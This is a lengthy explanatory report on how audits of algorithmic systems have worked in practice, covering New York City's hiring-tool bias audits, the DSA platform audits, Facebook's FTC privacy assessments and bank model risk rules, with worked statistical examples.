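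The students found no published audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but this doesn't show that those employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may be hiding an audit, or may have posted one where the students didn't look. Employers can also send applicants their notices by post or email instead of publishing them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law required any.

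Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody outside those companies can say how many. The sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it also doesn't show how often shops, warehouses and restaurants comply.

Some employers seem to be hiding bad results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing low ratios for two groups, although it may have just stopped using the tool in the city.

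Hiding a bad audit can be rational, because publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while publishing nothing risks only the city's fine. Wright and colleagues argue that the lawsuit could cost much more. The federal settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000. That is less than the city's theoretical maximum fine, but what matters to employers is the fine they expect to pay, and the city has given them little reason to expect one.

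### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six that includes two American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) researchers, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

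Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found nine such ratios in 386, but their figure counts ratios rather than audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios. If each independently had a 9/386 chance of being below 0.8, then 1 − (377/386)²³, or about 42 per cent, of full audits would contain at least one. The difference in what was counted therefore explains most of the apparent conflict. The two samples also cover different periods.

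All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41 per cent of the sets of results with low ratios, a non-white group was selected or scored highly at less than four-fifths the rate of a white group. The rest had no clear pattern.

These figures rest on poor data. In 83 per cent of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The department doesn't let auditors infer race or sex from other information. Auditors must leave these applicants out and report how many there were.

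Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if every applicant whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 per cent of men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 30 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95/150, or 63 per cent. If the men's rate stayed at 50 per cent, the women's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27 times the men's.

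By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28 per cent. This still shows that many ratios that look acceptable might not be if the unknown applicants' backgrounds were known. But even the lower figure assumes the worst possible outcomes among those applicants, so it isn't an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

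Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. In a small group, one person can change the ratio substantially. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. But a percentage is the wrong test, because it also lets auditors leave out groups that are large enough to measure. In a pooled audit of 100,000 people, for example, a group making up 1 per cent has 1,000 members.

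Test data caused fewer problems only because fewer audits used them (16 per cent of reports). Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which provide no information about how the tool scores real applicants. One set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Many audits had simpler defects. More than half reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible because the law divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. For 86 per cent of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which employers must publish. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure.

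Better auditors would solve only some of these problems. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also worry that auditors depend on whatever data the client gives them. They suggest that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and run them with the developer and auditor to check that the data describe the system in use.

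### Enforcement up to late 2026

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three things that people can report: an employer had no audit, didn't post the results, or didn't give notice. Claims that a tool discriminated go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Applicants are badly placed to complain because employers rarely mention software in rejection letters. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the department had received no complaints and brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, more than a year after it began enforcing the law. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who has written a book on hiring algorithms, said the law "has no teeth".

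In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

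The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data used and the publication of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

No tribunal has ruled on the 17 potential violations. But the review may understate the problem, because it left out employers that should have had an audit but never published one. The department took the names of all 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled.

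In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. This is weak evidence that employers were complying, because an agency that relies on complaints will miss violations that nobody reports. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state had identified.

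DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and conducted the HireVue audits with repeated results. Both firms gain business when employers fear enforcement, so their predictions of a tougher approach deserve some caution. Their accounts of the Comptroller's main findings do agree, however.

The department has a new commissioner with a record of enforcement, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. In his first ten months, the department gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and focused on algorithmic decisions, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation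 and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

The department can recover large sums when it pursues a case. Its new data division helped win $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers in a case about pay, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. No fine under Local Law 144 is known as of November 2026, though the city may have imposed one without announcing it.

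### Whether hiring has become fairer

No known study measures the law's effect on discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that the law, as it stands, makes such a study impossible, because researchers can't tell which employers it covers or which have withheld their results. Tracking the published ratios over time doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the original. Employers often replaced the earlier audit with the new one at the same web address.

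The best argument for the law is that it produced information nobody had before. The 116 audits are flawed, but more than half contain a result that would interest a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer, and employers paid for the audits. The law also created a market for auditors and gave other legislatures a working example to improve on. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call it an important step and a precedent, though they sell compliance software and so have a commercial interest in praising it.

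Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it may help most by making companies measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. They have a little evidence for this from one employer, which told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that some of his clients had done the same.

Applicants may not benefit when employers stop using hiring software. Schellmann describes a tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and candidates are better off without it. But she doesn't favour leaving everything to people either, since human recruiters have underestimated women, people of colour and people with disabilities for decades. Schulman's clients in private equity and investment banking worried that without software they would fall back on word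 of mouth and alumni networks, which the law doesn't require them to audit.

Several of the law's defects would be easy to fix. Wright and colleagues would apply the duty to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the tool, which would remove most of the doubt about who is covered. They also want a central public register, as do Gerchick and colleagues. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they concede that any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. With a minimum, a bad audit result would have consequences, but employers would also have another reason to choose favourable data. Under the present rules on pooling data, employer 1 would pass.

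## Yearly audits of large online platforms

Auditors check the largest online platforms in the European Union each year. They judge whether a company has met dozens of duties, including a duty to find and reduce the harm that its recommendation and moderation algorithms could do. Their job is much wider than that of New York's auditors, who calculate one kind of ratio for one kind of software. Before these audits began, the United States had tried regular outside checks on a single platform, Facebook.

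### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, Facebook settled accusations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about how much of their information it kept private from third-party apps. The settlement required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. According to the Daily Herald, the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC.

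PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" from February 2015 to February 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018). The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data without their informed consent from 2014 to 2016, which overlapped with both this assessment period and the previous one. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, puts the number of people affected at 87 million.

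More than half of the 54 pages in the public copy of PwC's report are fully redacted, and readers can't tell whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. But PwC's conclusion was about controls, which are a company's internal procedures, such as a rule that staff review an app before it can request users' data. An assessor can confirm that staff follow such a rule without knowing what the app's maker later did with the data.

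In July 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and changed the assessor's duties. According to the FTC (2019), the new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. These changes suggest that the earlier assessments had relied heavily on management's word.

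PwC had itself become more critical by then. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC told Facebook that June that it couldn't complete its work, but would otherwise have concluded that the privacy controls were not effective enough. The FTC was investigating Facebook at the time. PwC may have looked harder because of the scandal or found new problems. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, attributed the weakness of the whole arrangement to underspending, telling the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do oversight "on the cheap".

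### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these rules. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, Google Search, Booking.com and Pornhub. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine, in August 2026.

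Article 34 requires each of these companies to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that come from the design or use of its service, including its algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds. Together, the two articles amount to a risk-management programme.

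Suppose a video app notices that teenagers who linger on one dieting video soon see little else. Under Article 34, the company should identify this as a risk to children's health, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and work out how much its recommender system (the software that picks what each user sees) contributes. Under Article 35, it should reduce the risk, perhaps by limiting how many such videos the system shows in a row. The company must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Separate articles require it to explain the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language and to offer a version that doesn't use profiling.

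Article 37 requires the platform to hire and pay an independent organisation every year to audit its compliance with these duties, with many others on advertising, complaints and reporting, and with any voluntary codes it has joined. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. An auditor can't take the job if it has sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the past year, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, calls these independence requirements substantial. They are stricter than New York's, although the platform still chooses its auditor.

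For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. The last two come with recommendations. The platform then has a month to write an audit implementation report, in which it either adopts the recommendations or explains why not and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit within about three months of the audit's completion. A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own, although the Commission can use it when supervising the platform. The Commission has to establish a breach itself before it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

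### How much an auditor has to test

Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out the detailed rules for these audits. It requires "reasonable" assurance, which the European Commission (2024) explains as high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatement. Auditors must also consider audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about whether the platform has met a duty.

Audit risk has three components. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform of this kind would break the duty if it had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own procedures would fail to prevent or catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. The regulation's definition names these components, and the standard model in financial auditing multiplies them:

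audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent. Of 1,000 such platforms, 800 would break the duty without safeguards, and 400 would still break it with them. The auditor has to catch at least 350 of those 400 to leave no more than 50 undetected.

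The permitted detection risk determines how much testing the auditor does. If a platform in breach fails to explain 5 per cent of its decisions to remove users' posts, an auditor who checks n decisions at random has a 0.95ⁿ chance of finding no failure. The auditor needs to check 41 decisions to bring this chance below 12.5 per cent.

If the platform's managers convince the auditor that their procedures are excellent and that control risk is only 0.1, the permitted detection risk rises to 62.5 per cent, and checking ten decisions is enough. But if control risk is actually 0.5, the audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 24 per cent, nearly five times what the auditor intended. An assessor who takes management's word, which the FTC's new order for Facebook forbids, can make this mistake without noticing.

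The formula works best for duties with countable results. It is much less useful for judging whether a company has done enough about the dieting videos. There is no agreed line between enough and too little, so the auditor can't say what would count as a wrong conclusion or how likely one is.

### What the auditors concluded

Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first audits in late 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* points out that many of the accounting firms had existing relationships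 with the platforms.

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, reports that every audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025.

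One failed duty is normally enough to make an overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets most of its duties can still receive a negative opinion. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each would have a probability of 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, of failing at least one. Opinions on single duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 11 per cent of these were negative in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it was partly describing its own work.

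The change varied widely between duties:

| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 round | Negative opinions, 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining recommender systems and offering choices | 13–25% | 0% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | about 26% | 5% |
| Explaining decisions to restrict content | 26% | 5% |
| Telling people what was decided about content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved expert groups | 0% | 23% |

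Some of this variation may come from the auditors. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how audits of eight platforms treated a rule on disclosing paid promotion by influencers. All eight received a passing opinion, although the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently and some tested it more rigorously than others. KPMG also found that many reports didn't consistently explain how the auditor had tested each duty.

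Auditors mostly checked paperwork when they assessed compliance with the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors asked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure against it. In at least three audits, for example, auditors recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not say in any of the three that the platform should have assessed a particular feature before launching it. That would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

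FTI's audit of X was the only first-round audit with negative conclusions on the risk duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but didn't produce it. Under its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up could also increase risk.

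X declined to adopt FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 platforms in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert acknowledges that the law doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor and that other EU audit rules require rotation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but under Article 37 a platform can replace a strict auditor with a more cautious one.

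### Why auditors declined to judge

BDO was following a policy of the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give an opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. In the first round, this left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without opinions on Articles 34 and 35. In the second, auditors reached no conclusion on these duties for roughly one platform in six.

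The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and reports that the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts whether the law allows such refusals. Refusing is at least more honest than giving a positive opinion based on too little evidence, but an auditor can instead state what it found and on what evidence, as FTI did, and leave the Commission to reach its own view. The Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so the policy leaves readers without an auditor's opinion in the cases where they most need one.

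Auditors have a stronger defence for their caution about what counts as adequate risk management, because Articles 34 and 35 set no benchmarks. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" opinions on these articles to wording that is open to broad and subjective interpretation, and it wants more guidance. Zornetta, who studied the first round of audits, notes that financial auditors work with standards developed over decades, whereas platforms still report in different formats and with different metrics. Financial auditors also check a bank's procedures rather than every transaction, so examining a platform's procedures is not in itself lax.

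The Commission has begun to set clearer standards. In July 2025, it issued guidelines on protecting children online. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies compared their measures with these guidelines in their 2026 reports. With a clearer standard, auditors can be more specific. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the site's reasons for refusing to introduce site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

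### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

The Commission's decisions can be used to check the auditors' work, since the Commission and the auditors apply the same law to the same companies. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission found X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and its public archive of advertisements was neither transparent nor reliably accessible. The Commission also found that X had failed to give researchers access to public data.

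BDO had completed its audit of X three months earlier and reached no negative conclusion on any duty. The overall audit opinion on X was still negative, but KPMG attributes this to the number of Commission investigations under way. In its discussion of the advertising archive, the full decision by the European Commission (2026) also answers X's claim about the conclusions of the independent audit. X thus tried to use an audit as a defence, but the Commission still found a breach. FTI's negative conclusions on the risk duties can't be compared with this fine because the Commission was still investigating those duties when it imposed the fine.

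KPMG declined to judge AliExpress's compliance with Articles 34 and 35 in 2024. In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching those articles over the sale of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress has said it will appeal. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that, among other failings, AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products. An auditor can check reviewers' workloads from staff records.

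The Commission used a more direct check in its case against Temu, another marketplace. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. Temu's 2024 risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping, seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods, and hadn't properly assessed whether its recommender system helped to spread them, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), which announced the fine in May 2026. Temu had published no audit by the end of 2025, so the public had no audit opinion to compare with the test results.

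Auditors and the Commission have also disagreed over whether platforms give researchers adequate access to data. No platform received a negative opinion on this duty in the second round of audits. But the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of it in October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025), and found X in breach that December. KPMG concedes that limited testing and the Commission's investigations constrained what auditors could conclude.

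Auditors had noticed similar problems in other areas. In the first round, 22 per cent of opinions on the public archives of advertisements were negative and 56 per cent came with comments. The Commission later acted against X and TikTok over such archives. Auditors also found widespread faults in how platforms handle reports of illegal content, the subject of another preliminary finding against Meta. These audit results describe the industry as a whole, so they don't establish that an auditor warned about the specific fault for which the Commission pursued a company.

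The comparison is also limited because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects. Its findings can reveal breaches that auditors missed or declined to judge, but not how often auditors' positive opinions are correct. To estimate that, the Commission would have to recheck a random sample of the duties on which auditors gave positive opinions.

### Whether platforms have changed

The fall in negative opinions suggests that platforms fixed some problems between the two rounds. KPMG found that platforms now generally explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, although many still say too little about each one's weight. Several platforms have stopped showing minors any advertisements, which goes further than the Act's ban on profiling them for advertising.

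But the falling percentages may exaggerate the improvement, because they cover only duties on which an auditor gave an opinion. When BDO withheld judgement on duties that FTI had marked as failures, the negative opinions on X disappeared from the count without X having to change anything. The second round also included four new platforms. KPMG itself says there is little evidence that platforms' corrections to their systems for handling reports of illegal content will last.

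The audits' effects are also hard to separate from those of the Commission's pressure. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025, and Meta agreed in November 2026 to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Both followed investigations by the Commission, which can impose fines. X's refusal of FTI's recommendations and Pornhub's second failing grade suggest that an audit alone is much less effective.

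The risk assessments have become more detailed. Scott and Jahangir report that Snapchat added risks such as the recruitment of children into crime, and that Google added the risk of people using AI while thinking about suicide. But on 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, millions of which had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding. In the first round of audits, Meta's auditor had declined to give an opinion on the relevant duties.

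Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports don't establish whether users are any safer. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the European civil society group ECNL, concludes that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. The Temu investigation suggests one way to get better evidence. Testers could buy the same kinds of products every year from marketplaces under the audit duty and from smaller ones outside it, then check whether the share of dangerous chargers fell faster on the audited marketplaces.

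## Risk controls for banks' decision models

Banks have checked their statistical models for decades, and they can compare the models' predictions with whether borrowers repay, which is easy to count. A bank may use one model to decide who gets a loan and another to estimate how much its investments could lose. Some of these models fall under newer AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

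US supervisors issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on checking models in 2000. In April 2011, they set out a full programme in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is management-based regulation, which requires firms to analyse and control their own risks but lets them choose the measures. Colorado has since imposed similar duties on insurers that use algorithms.

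### The programme, step by step

SR 11-7 defined a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, which covered both simple scoring formulas and machine-learning systems. It defined model risk as the potential for bad consequences when a bank relies on a flawed model or misuses a sound one.

When a bank builds a model, for example to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay as agreed, it first enters the model in an inventory of those in use, in development or recently retired. It then considers how much depends on the model, which the guidance calls materiality. A model that decides most of the bank's lending needs much closer scrutiny than one that forecasts how many people will visit a branch. The developers also have to document the model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with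 it to understand how it works and where it may fail.

The next step is validation, usually by staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may run some of the tests themselves if an independent person reviews the work critically. Validators check whether the design makes sense, whether staff are using the model as intended, and whether its predictions match what happened. They do the same for models bought from vendors. Under SR 11-7, banks were to review every model at least once a year.

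Comparing predictions with outcomes is called back-testing. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, the bank expects 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so the bank should see more than 228 defaults in only about one year in 40. If 260 borrowers default, the model is probably too optimistic. But defaults are not really independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once, and the validator has to work out whether the bank had a bad model or a bad year. If the model is at fault, the bank should adjust or rebuild it, or restrict its use.

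The guidance calls good criticism of a model "effective challenge", which depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Validators are still bank employees, so they are not independent auditors. The bank's internal audit department checks whether the whole programme works, and government examiners then assess it. Teams of examiners monitor the largest banks continuously.

### The 2026 replacement

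On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the steps but makes them much easier to ignore. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

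The new guidance drops the yearly review and lets banks decide how often to validate a model. It describes a model inventory as common industry practice, whereas SR 11-7 said that banks should keep one. It still calls for critics independent enough to be objective, but adds that the quality of validation depends on rigour, not on how a bank organises its staff. It also narrows model risk to "adverse financial consequences". A credit model that rejects good customers has such consequences for the bank, though they may be small compared with the harm to those customers.

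The new guidance covers machine learning but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some autonomy. It therefore covers a machine-learning model that estimates an applicant's probability of default from their records, but not a language model that reads the application and writes a recommendation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdrew the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

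In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help examiners review the excluded systems, including those that make credit decisions. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Examiners may judge a system by what could happen if it fails rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can initiate transactions might therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. But the framework sets no new expectations for banks, as Newsroom America reported, so it gives examiners better questions to ask but no standard to hold banks to.

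The OCC and the FDIC have told examiners to focus on material financial risks and have limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. Even if they do, the agencies have given them less reason to use those tools on harms that cost the bank little.

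### Models that set a bank's own capital requirement

Some of the strongest evidence on approved risk models comes from cases where banks had a financial reason to underestimate risk. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed for the loan.

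The bank's supervisor had to approve the models first. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match the actual defaults.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how well model-based regulation worked between 2008 and 2012. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, so their results concern lending to companies, not the scoring of individuals. Of the 1,603 banks studied, 45 applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time. Until a portfolio's model was approved, the bank still reported default estimates for its loans, but these didn't affect the bank's capital requirement.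 Within the same bank, a low estimate therefore reduced the capital requirement for some loans but not others.

Under the approved models, the average estimated chance of default was 1.8 per cent. The share of borrowers that actually defaulted was higher in all five years, ranging from 2.1 to 3.0 per cent. For loans awaiting approval, the average estimate was 2.6 per cent and the actual rate ranged from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent. The financial crisis can't easily explain this difference, because it should have disrupted both sets of estimates, and the gap between them persisted through the recovery.

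The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one with an approved model for the loan and one still awaiting approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

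The error was largest for the borrowers that looked safest. Behn and colleagues divided about 238,000 observations of loans under approved models into four equal groups:

| Estimated chance of default | Actual default rate ÷ estimated rate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
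| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By their rough calculation, if the requirement had followed actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

An individual bank might have struggled to see this in its own back-tests. In the safest-looking group, the average estimated default rate was 0.06 per cent and the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. A bank with 200 such borrowers would have seen no defaults in about a third of years, since 0.9947²⁰⁰ is about 0.35. The error becomes obvious only in a much larger pool of loans, which the central bank had because banks had to report to its register every quarter.

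The approved models were, however, better than those awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. This seems to be partly because supervisors had held back models with unsatisfactory results, and partly because banks had started with the portfolios for which they had the most data. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still misestimate every borrower's risk. If a model estimates default risks of 1, 2 and 4 per cent for three borrowers whose true risks are 2, 4 and 8 per cent, a validator who tested only the ranking would pass it, even though every estimate is half what it should be.

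Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. They don't allege fraud, and they found no sign that banks marked down existing borrowers once a model was approved. The problem was worse in loans made after the reform than in those made just before it. Banks needed permission to change an approved model, but some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, were matters of judgement. Staff could also leave out bad news, and checking the formula would not have revealed this.

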